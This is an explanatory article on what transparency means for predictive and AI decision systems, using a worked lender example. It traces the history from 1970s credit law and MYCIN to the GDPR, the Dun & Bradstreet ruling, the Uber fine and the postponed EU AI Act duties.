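# Transparency as a requirement for AI systems: why it is new and why it is hard to meet

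## What it means for a predictive algorithm to be transparent

A predictive algorithm is a procedure that turns facts about a person into a score that predicts something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant on bail will return for trial. Developers usually derive it from records of past cases. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use the scores to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or release. The organisation that builds or sells the algorithm is its provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions about people is its deployer. Sometimes a single firm is both.

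Transparency means giving a stated audience the information it needs to understand or check a system or its decisions. The definition includes both the audience and the subject because a system can be only partly transparent. For example, a lender can open its files to a regulator but tell applicants nothing, or publish its formula without disclosing how often the formula is wrong.

Take an invented lender that scores applicants like this:

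score = 20 + 0.8 × yearly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in the current job − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. One applicant earns 40,000 euros a year, has spent three years in the same job and has missed one payment. The applicant's score is 20 + 32 + 6 − 10 = 48, so the lender refuses the loan. Many real systems have far more inputs and no formula that a person could follow. This formula is simple, so if the applicant still cannot find something out, complexity is not the reason.

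### From old loan files to a stored decision

A system involves training data, data sources, input variables, weights, an objective and source code, and an organisation can release each of these separately, to different people and under different conditions. For this reason, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reject treating a lender's disclosure of its algorithm as a yes-or-no question.

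The lender derived its formula from old loan files. It could state where the files came from, which years they cover and what sorts of borrower they include. An outsider could then tell whether the score has any basis for a given applicant. For example, if nearly all the borrowers were salaried employees, the weights are a poor guide to a freelancer.

Someone then chose a target and a set of inputs. "Good borrower" can be defined in several ways. The lender may have counted everyone who repaid in full within five years, or everyone with a clean record after twelve months, and some people pass one test and fail the other. Disclosing the target shows what the system predicts, which can differ from what the organisation cares about. Disclosing the inputs shows which facts the system uses. Counting years in the current job, for instance, lowers the score of everyone who has recently changed jobs,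 including those who moved to better-paid work.

In training, a program searches for the weights that best fit past outcomes, and the developers test the result on cases they held back. A specialist could tell from a description of this stage where the 0.8, the 2 and the 10 came from and how well they predict new cases, but a lay applicant would gain little from it.

If the lender shows the applicant the inputs as well as the score of 48, the applicant can spot an incorrect input. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Removing it raises the score to 58, which still fails, so the applicant also learns that correcting the error would not be enough to get the loan.

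A manager chose the threshold of 60 by weighing the cost of defaults against the profit from further loans; it was not learned from the training data. With a threshold of 45, this applicant would have received the loan. Publishing the threshold together with the default rates at different scores would show the trade-off the manager made.

After setting the threshold, the lender may leave the decision to software or to an employee who looks at the score. The lender could disclose whether employees may override the score and how often they do. A rule that a human makes every final decision has little effect if employees have never overridden the score.

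Finally, the lender may keep a record of the inputs, the score, the version of the formula, who made the decision and, years later, whether the borrower repaid. People need these records to investigate a single refusal or to calculate totals across many decisions. Cofone and Strandburg would first make two sets of totals compulsory: the distribution of decisions across groups and the system's error profile. The error profile includes the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the predicted problem whom the system still flags. For the lender, false positives are applicants who would have repaid but were refused. In their view, neither set of totals reveals a trade secret or helps anyone game the system, and a deployer who cannot produce an error profile for a consequential system fails a minimum standard.

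The lender would have difficulty meeting that demand because it sees repayments only from people it approved and doesn't know whether those it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg therefore accept estimates, provided the organisation discloses how it made them. They add that anyone can count decisions by group without knowing who would have repaid.

### What a published formula settles

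Suppose the lender publishes the formula and the threshold on its website. The refused applicant can now work out that the score fell 12 points short, that the missed payment accounts for ten of them, and that an income of 55,000 euros would have closed the gap. Anyone can check the arithmetic. But the formula doesn't show why the lender counts years in the job rather than, say, savings, or why it set the threshold at 60. A public formula can also predict badly, and readers would need records of outcomes to know how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid.

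In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that it calls the world's first completely transparent one for creditworthiness checks. It assigns points for twelve criteria, down from roughly 100, and consumers can add up their own total (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). Consumers and companies see the same number. Yet the consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although nothing in their finances or payment habits had changed. One of them told the Bavarian consumer advice centre that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. These people can look up which criterion lowered their score, but they still seem to lack a reason why that criterion should count, which the table of points does not give.

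In September, reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA runs other models besides the public one, including a separate mortgage score (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Companies can also obtain additional credit data on request, according to *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). SCHUFA rejects the charge that it lacks transparency. Even if the public score is as open as SCHUFA maintains, a home buyer who has added up all twelve criteria correctly may still not know which score the bank consulted.

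Publishing an algorithm's code does not always make it transparent. MOOC.fi's *What is transparency?*, part of an online course on the ethics of AI, shows a short piece of code that draws a random sample of 2,000 people. Most readers cannot tell what the code does, though a statistician sees it at a glance. The course adds that someone who lacks the data usually learns little even from the exact algorithm.

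### Who needs to know what

A person affected by a decision needs the facts of their own case: the inputs, the reasons, and enough detail to contest a mistake. The official who works with the score needs to know what it covers and when to distrust it, in a form that is quick to read, because a loan officer with forty applications to process will not read documentation written for auditors. *Update Opacity* (2026), which covers what people should learn when an AI system changes, recommends short, actionable notices inside the software that front-line staff already use. For auditors, it recommends fuller documentation that ties each change to test evidence and stored records.

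The public has a different interest, since citizens may want to judge whether a court should use a risk score at all. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) ask developers of criminal-justice tools to publish where the tools are in use, how many decisions they have made and how those decisions turned out. Where full publication would do harm, Cofone and Strandburg would let an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court see the details on the public's behalf. They concede that these intermediaries have interests of their own, so it matters, for example, who pays the auditor.

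Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, build the audience into the definition. For them a system is transparent to a role, such as job candidate or appeals assessor, to the degree that people in that role can get answers to the questions that their rights and duties give them reason to ask. They tried the idea out on an AI recruitment tool before a municipality put it to use. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. Brännström and colleagues mapped the existing hiring process, partly through interviews with staff, and compared it with several ways of fitting the tool in. In one version the AI ranking replaces the separate scores that recruiters and hiring managers used to bring to a shortlisting meeting. In another the meeting disappears, and a cut-off on the AI score decides who goes further. Some of their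 verdicts on whether a role could get its answer:

| Role | Question | Existing process | AI ranking, then a meeting | AI cut-off, no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, by asking another role | Partly, by asking another role | Partly, by asking another role |
| Recruiter | Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
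| HR manager | Which steps touch personal data, and can anyone trace it? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor | Did staff follow the prescribed procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

The recruiter's problem in the last column arises because no human assessor sees the candidates below the cutoff. The cause of the HR manager's problem is less obvious. The software scores most candidates, but the provider sends a minority to human evaluators, and the ranked list doesn't show which ones. The evaluators consider earlier answers when judging later ones, whereas the software scores each answer separately. The recruiter therefore can't tell whether two candidates with equal scores were assessed in the same way.

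The appeals assessor does better with the tool than without it, because the software at least leaves logs. The municipality's staff had kept few notes of why they shortlisted whom, so nobody could reconstruct an old decision. A process is not transparent just because only humans are involved. The researchers made these judgments themselves, for one employer and one tool, and deliberately did not consider whether a candidate would understand the answer.

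### Interpretability, explanation, auditability, accountability

Writers on the subject often use these words as if they meant the same as transparency, and the lender shows how they come apart.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into a score. The lender's formula is interpretable even if no applicant ever sees it.

An explanation is an account of a particular output for a particular person, for example "the missed payment lowered your score by ten points". When nobody can read the model, a separate method can produce such an account afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it does not make the model itself any more readable. Brännström and colleagues warn that if a system does not contain the information needed to answer a question, explanation methods can at best approximate an answer and at worst mislead.

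Auditability means that qualified outsiders can examine and judge the relevant processes and records. The lender would be auditable if it let a supervisor's staff run thousands of test applications and read the old files, even if it published nothing.

Accountability requires another party with some power. Felzmann and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The lender could disclose everything and still be unaccountable if a consumer group showed that no evidence supports the threshold of 60 but nobody could make the lender change it. Felzmann and colleagues give Wikipedia as a real example. Anyone can look up every edit, but the person or bot behind a false statement may never have to justify it.

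### The system around the algorithm, and its design

To a computer scientist, an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step description of how to solve a class of problems. Most of what the refused applicant might want to know about the lender falls outside that definition. For this reason, Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, argue that people should speak of transparency "in AI" rather than algorithmic transparency, using "AI" for the whole arrangement of which the algorithm is one part. They cite a 2019 report on "algorithmic transparency" in which algorithms are only one of seven matters to address, alongside data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. They also point out that programmers very rarely write discrimination into code. Unfair results tend to arise when a learning procedure is applied to a particular set of data, and a review of the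 code would very likely miss them.

Larsson and Heintz then set out six aspects that research on explaining models tends to leave out:

- ownership of code and data, including trade secrets
- the danger that openness in the wrong place invites abuse
- how much ordinary users understand about data and algorithms
- the words and symbols that translate mathematics for them
- the trade in consumer data, which hides where information came from
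- the scattering of personalised outcomes over many people

The last of these is easy to overlook because each refused applicant sees only one refusal, and a supervisory agency with limited access may never see the pattern.

They argue convincingly for the wider scope, but less convincingly for the label "AI". They admit that AI has no agreed definition, and few people would call the lender's one-line formula AI, although nearly every question about data, targets and thresholds applies to it. The six aspects are also mostly obstacles, so they are more useful for predicting where disclosure will fail than for telling an organisation what to disclose. A later version, *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), keeps user literacy as one of four headings but warns that a policy that counts on educated users can shift the work of scrutiny onto individuals.

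Some information cannot be recovered later if nobody recorded it at the time, such as the lender's reason for choosing 60. Felzmann and colleagues therefore propose "transparency by design", modelled on privacy by design, an approach from the 1990s that European data protection law later made binding. They set out nine principles in three phases. During development, the team should plan for transparency from the start, treat it as covering the whole decision process, and work out who will read the information. Once the system runs, the organisation should explain what data it uses and how, justify its decision criteria, and disclose risks and what it has done to address them. The remaining principles concern management, and require the organisation to let auditors in, answer queries from outside, and report regularly. To meet the fifth principle, on decision criteria, the lender would have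 to defend years in the job as a fair and reliable basis for judging repayment, not just state that it uses them.

Felzmann and colleagues hold that the right level of transparency is the one that matches what people want. That level differs from group to group, and more disclosure is not always better. They concede that their principles come with no technical tools and would benefit from the views of the engineers and businesses meant to apply them. Organisations may not adopt the principles if their incentives discourage it, and Felzmann and colleagues see a possible role for regulation in such cases, as happened with privacy.

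## Why the requirement is new to AI

Governments and lenders had to explain themselves to the public long before anyone asked the same of AI. Sweden passed a law on access to state documents in 1766, though most other states long kept to bureaucratic secrecy, as Aula and Erkkilä recount in *AI and transparency* (2024). Laws on automated decisions followed in the 1970s, the same decade in which AI researchers at Stanford University built a medical program that could show its reasoning. This history complicates the claim that transparency is a new concept in AI.

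### Duties to give reasons, 1970 to 1995

The United States began with consumer credit, where lenders were replacing the judgement of loan officers with points systems. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants a right to the specific reasons. Under the regulation implementing the Act, failing to reach the qualifying score does not count as a reason. The example lender would have to tell its applicant what lowered the score, such as the missed payment, and not just that 48 is less than 60.

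France's data protection law of 1978 applied not only to credit. It barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. It also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing that an organisation relied on against them.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to grant a similar right. On request, an organisation had to tell people about the "logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data, at least where that processing made significant decisions without human involvement. The preamble added that this right must not harm trade secrets, so lawmakers already foresaw a conflict with commercial secrecy.

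These laws applied whatever technique a lender used. A lender that refused a loan using a learned model in 2015 was subject to them, just as one using a table of points was in 1980. For credit at least, the legal requirement is about fifty years old.

### MYCIN's explanations

The Stanford program MYCIN advised physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It was an expert system, meaning it applied rules its developers had obtained from human specialists. The project team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed MYCIN's current rule in the programming language Lisp. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, so they wrote a translator.

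A 1973 essay by Gorry persuaded them to go further. Gorry belonged to a group at MIT whose program for diagnosing kidney failure made good decisions. He argued that experts would use and improve such a program only if it explained its reasons in terms a physician could understand. Over the next two years, Randall Davis replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. The developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English. During a consultation, MYCIN kept a "history tree", a record of each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up this tree towards the program's overall goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

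In one example, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established, about the organism's Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), shape and need for oxygen. Then it prints the rule that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that MYCIN will use the category to identify the organism. When the physician asks HOW it established the oxygen fact, MYCIN cites another rule. For the Gram stain, it reports that the physician supplied the result.

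This is more than many current systems offer, but MYCIN could only display a rule, not justify it, which was a large gap. Davis himself had noted the missing justifications, according to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later chapter on the project. SCHUFA's public table of points has much the same gap. MYCIN also treated each question in isolation, and its developers found simple questions that could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

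MYCIN's explanations were for physicians and for the system's developers. The team's stated reasons for providing them were understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for treatment, so they needed to understand advice before acting on it. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a system of this kind. The team even used the phrase "system transparency". But the patient had no part in the exchange, and no law required the developers to explain anything.

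### What researchers valued and what guidelines demanded

Publication counts offer some evidence on the other side. Larsson and Heintz searched the Web of Science, a database of mainly journal articles, for the word "transparency" in publications from 1931 to 2018. They found almost nothing before 1970 and only small increases until 1989, after which the count rose to nearly 7,000 publications a year.

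This count is weak evidence about AI. The search covered all disciplines, and the leading ones were physics, materials science and optics, where the word usually means that light passes through something. The counts are also raw, so some of the rise must reflect growth in publishing. Computer science comes fifth, but engineers there often call a component "transparent" when users don't notice it, which is nearly the opposite of disclosure. The count fits better with a broader history given by Larsson and Heintz, in which "transparency" became a catchword of anti-corruption campaigns and financial regulation from the 1990s. Apart from early uses like the MYCIN team's, most writing on AI took up the word later.

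In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues test the claim more directly. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each and recorded every property that a sentence treated as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so as not to overlook ethical values, and added other values as they found them. In total, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences. Two people coded 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

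In the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, values connected with user rights and ethical principles appeared "very rarely if at all". No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and 98 did not mention possible harm. For a side experiment, the team listed the values that had at least 20 coded sentences. The list includes privacy, security and "understanding", which is labelled "for researchers", but not transparency or interpretability.

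The sample is biased towards general methods, which attract more citations because thousands of later papers can build on them. The four chosen years also leave out some prominent work on explanation, including the 2017 NeurIPS paper that introduced SHAP, now a standard way of giving each input a share of a model's output. The study therefore shows what was valued in the most influential research, but people were working on transparency elsewhere.

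*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise by machine on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Its ten values include performance, novelty and openness, but transparency has no category of its own. Openness here covers things like reproducibility and collaboration, which serve other researchers. Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. The study adds breadth but provides little evidence about rare values, because the team drew its list from the most popular values in 100 sampled abstracts.

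Ethics guidelines written for AI emphasize very different values from those in the machine-learning papers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. The table compares the guidelines' five most common principles with the five most common values in the machine-learning papers.

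| Rank | Highly cited papers (share of 100) | Ethics guidelines (share of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance, 96% | Transparency, 87% |
| 2 | Generalisation to new data or tasks, 89% | Justice and fairness, 81% |
| 3 | Building on past work, 88% | Avoiding harm, 71% |
| 4 | Quantitative evidence, 85% | Responsibility, 71% |
| 5 | Efficiency, 84% | Privacy, 56% |

The two lists have nothing in common, even though they partly cover the same years. About 88% of the guidelines came out after 2016, and the later papers in the sample date from 2018 and 2019. The groups of people behind the lists also overlapped, so a company could promise transparency in its principles while its researchers kept competing for accuracy. Private companies issued more of the guidelines than any other type of organisation, and Google and Microsoft, which both published principles, are among the firms whose share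 of highly cited papers had grown sharply.

Jobin and colleagues defined transparency broadly, counting explainability, interpretability, disclosure and several other terms as part of it. That breadth alone probably does not explain why transparency came first, because their justice category pools even more terms and came second. Another collection, cited in *ABOUT ML* (2019), a paper on documenting machine-learning systems, gives a similar result, with transparency in 47 of 50 statements.

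The guidelines agreed on little beyond the word "transparency". Some called for disclosure of source code, others for disclosure of a system's limitations, the person responsible or the sums invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from companies. Aula and Erkkilä see competing interests behind such differences. Citizens can invoke transparency to demand scrutiny of a decision, while companies can invoke it to argue for open markets and against regulation.

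### How the demand reached AI

The requirement is new partly because of how researchers measured progress. Machine-learning papers typically report how often a method is right on held-back test cases. Anyone can calculate this figure without understanding the model, so a method doesn't score higher for being easy to understand. According to Birhane and colleagues, some reviewers considered beating every earlier system a necessary contribution. An automated search of NeurIPS papers back to 1987 suggested that language about performance and accuracy gradually became more common, so this emphasis seems to have grown over time.

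Competition on accuracy favoured models learned from data over rules written by specialists. MYCIN could translate its rules into English because people had written them. A training program sets the numbers in a learned model, and there may be no rule behind them that anyone could state. In 2012 a neural network with about 60 million such numbers won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers switched to neural networks.

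Few outsiders had a reason to ask how these models worked while they were sorting photographs in laboratories. But organisations were also using algorithms to make decisions about people, and critics began to document the harm. Aula and Erkkilä attribute the calls for transparency to the spread of opaque systems, the rise of digital platforms that profit from user data, and fears of surveillance after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. In 2016 an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, gave the critics a prominent example. Much of the criticism had little to do with neural networks. COMPAS was opaque to defendants because its owner kept the formula secret, and secrecy can make even a simple formula opaque.

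The phrase "algorithmic transparency" dates from about this time. The magazine PCWorld used it in a headline in April 2015, for an article about the US Federal Trade Commission's concerns. Writers often credit the phrase to a later article, published in 2016 by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, on how news organisations use algorithms.

Researchers had already held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning alongside NeurIPS in 2014, and by 2018 the subject had its own annual conference, where Birhane and colleagues later published their study. The workshop's organisers also wrote principles for accountable algorithms, which Jobin and colleagues included among the 84 guidelines they reviewed. People who wanted to work on transparency now had somewhere to publish where reviewers did not judge their work mainly on accuracy.

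Legislators came next, partly returning to their own earlier work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, kept the 1995 directive's reference to the "logic involved" and required "meaningful information" about it. Rules aimed specifically at AI took longer. In 2019 more than 350 organisations tested a checklist drawn up by the EU's expert group on AI. Larsson and Heintz quote the European Commission, which concluded from the feedback that existing law in many economic sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

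### The old duty and the new kind of model

The requirement is new to AI because it is a duty to explain to outsiders a model that nobody wrote by hand. American lenders in the 1970s had to give outsiders reasons for their decisions, but their staff could read the points tables behind those decisions. MYCIN's developers built an AI program that displayed explanations of its conclusions, but only for its professional users, and specialists had supplied its rules.

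Credit scoring blurs this distinction a little. Statisticians were already calculating points from old loan files in the 1970s, so in a sense nobody wrote those points tables by hand either. But a table fit on one page, and an employee could read it to see which items had lowered the applicant's score most. A lender whose model contains millions of learned numbers must give the applicant the same kind of explanation, but may not know which items mattered most.

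## What the law requires organisations to tell people

In Europe, what the example lender must tell its refused applicant depends largely on whether software or an employee made the decision. If software refused the loan by itself, the applicant can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If an employee considered the score of 48 and then refused, the GDPR may entitle the applicant to little more than a copy of the data. Newer EU laws on AI and consumer credit cover some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. American credit law requires the lender to explain a refusal whether software or an employee made it.

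### What the GDPR requires, and when

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

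A decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if an employee opens the file. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities called for meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies when an employee confirms every score without reading it.

Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties to inform. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from another source, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when the person asks. In each case the organisation must disclose that it makes automated decisions, and must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The example lender would have to state on its application form that software calculates a score from income, years in the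 job and missed payments, and that a low score leads to refusal. After a refusal, the applicant could ask for more information, and the lender would normally have a month to answer.

Many lenders buy credit scores instead of calculating them, so a bank can refuse a loan based on a score that only the credit bureau can explain. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, argued that it made no decisions about anyone because it supplied the scores and lenders decided on the loans. In December 2023 the EU's highest court rejected that argument in case C-634/21. As Rijo summarises the judgment, a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The bureau must then explain the score to the borrower directly, even though the borrower may never have dealt with it.

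### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself, and lawmakers left it out of Article 22. Organisations must supply the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before they decide anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi interpreted it the same way.

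Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use their other rights, such as contesting a refusal. A general description of the system would rarely do that. Shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued that opinion had shifted towards a right to explanation. It cited the court's adviser in the SCHUFA case, who wanted people to receive both the method of calculation and the reasons for their own result.

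The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

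An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the company had told CK too little. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, declined to act, although the company had given her no further information. She went to court again. The judges in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what the company should hand over: her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

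The Court of Justice took a different approach and held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because few people would understand either. The company also cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain.

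The judges reached this result mainly by considering the purpose of the information. CK has a right to contest an automated decision, and she can't use that right properly without knowing the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The judges also relied on the preamble, which Wachter and colleagues had considered too weak to create a right.

As one acceptable form of explanation, the court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For the example lender that is easy. If software refused the loan by itself, the lender could write:

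> Our software refused your application, and no employee took part. You scored 48 and needed 60. The software based your score on three facts: your income of 40,000 euros, your three years in your current job and one missed payment. A higher income and more years in the job raise the score, and missed payments lower it. You would have reached 60 with an income of 55,000 euros or with nine years in the job. You would have scored 58 without the missed payment. You may contest the refusal, give us your view and ask an employee to review the decision.

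This letter probably satisfies the judgment, though it doesn't justify the threshold of 60. A lender whose model nobody can interpret would need a post-hoc explanation method to write a similar letter.

CK and her expert wanted to verify the company's answer, but she got less on this point. The applicant can check whether the lender has the right income on file, because Article 15 separately guarantees access to the data. But the applicant has to trust that the lender used those three facts and no others.

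### Who decides whether something is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more because its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally gave people no right of access where an answer would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. According to the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets must not lead a company to withhold all information.

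The example lender would have little to protect, because an attentive reader can work out all three weights from its letter. An extra 15,000 euros of income is worth 12 points, so each thousand is worth 0.8, and the other two weights can be calculated the same way. A few such statements would reveal much less about a model with hundreds of inputs.

The ruling takes the decision on secrecy away from the company, but it helps only people who are prepared to complain. CK won her first court case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the ruling came in February 2025. Later cases could move faster because they could rely on the ruling. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied it and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper answer.

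### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty in this area so far is a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. The Dutch data protection authority imposed it because Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked.

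The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine. As of 8 October 2026, there was no final ruling.

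The fine is a single sum for both breaches, so it doesn't show how much a company would be fined for poor information alone. The fine also depends on reading Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. The data protection authorities have read it that way since 2017, but Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change this. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may make decisions automatically. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help the lender in the example. The old wording was still in force in October 2026.

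### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can stop people getting a loan and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses.

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the input data it needs and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The lender in the example built its own formula, so it would have nobody to instruct. If it had bought the formula, it would need these instructions before it could explain anything to an applicant.

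Providers must also enter high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which the public can search. Each entry states what the system is for and gives a basic description of its data and logic. Public authorities must register their use of these systems too, but private companies generally do not have to. Someone refused a loan could therefore read about a credit-scoring product in the database without finding out whether their bank uses it.

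Deployers that use a high-risk system to make or support a decision about someone must also tell that person. An affected person can ask for an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

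The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated.

If a system is on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. A lender could therefore keep an old model for years without having to meet the high-risk rules, which gives it a reason not to replace the model with a better one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

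### Whether Article 86 already applies

The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX of the Act, while the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. On that basis, the right has existed since 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also reads the postponement as limited to Chapter III, though it mentions the Act's general transparency rules, not Article 86.

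The right probably has no practical effect yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is among those the EU postponed. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems also frees deployers of every system in use in December 2026 from Article 86 and the other high-risk rules, because those systems are on the market before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list Article 86 among the rules enforceable from August 2026.

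An applicant who cited Article 86 today would have an argument, but probably a losing one.

Once it takes effect, Article 86 will apply only where no other EU law grants the same right. If software alone refused the loan, the GDPR applies instead. The new right matters when a person makes the decision with the help of a score. The lender might then have to write that the software produced a score of 48, that a loan officer also looked at the applicant's savings, and that the officer saw no reason to depart from the score.

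The consumer federation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also apply to Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful". BEUC also proposes that deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons quickly if they think they owe no explanation. Article 86 currently contains no deadline.

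### Consumer credit, the UK and the Spanish workplace

For ordinary loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive matters more at present. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so details can differ between countries. Its threshold is much lower than Article 22's, since it is enough that the assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal.

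The lender must tell the applicant without delay that it has refused the application, that it used automated processing, and that the applicant can ask for a human assessment. The letter shown earlier would cover most of this. If a loan officer had made the final decision, the lender would have to replace the sentence saying that no employee took part, but would still have to give the explanation on request. The directive generally covers loans up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages.

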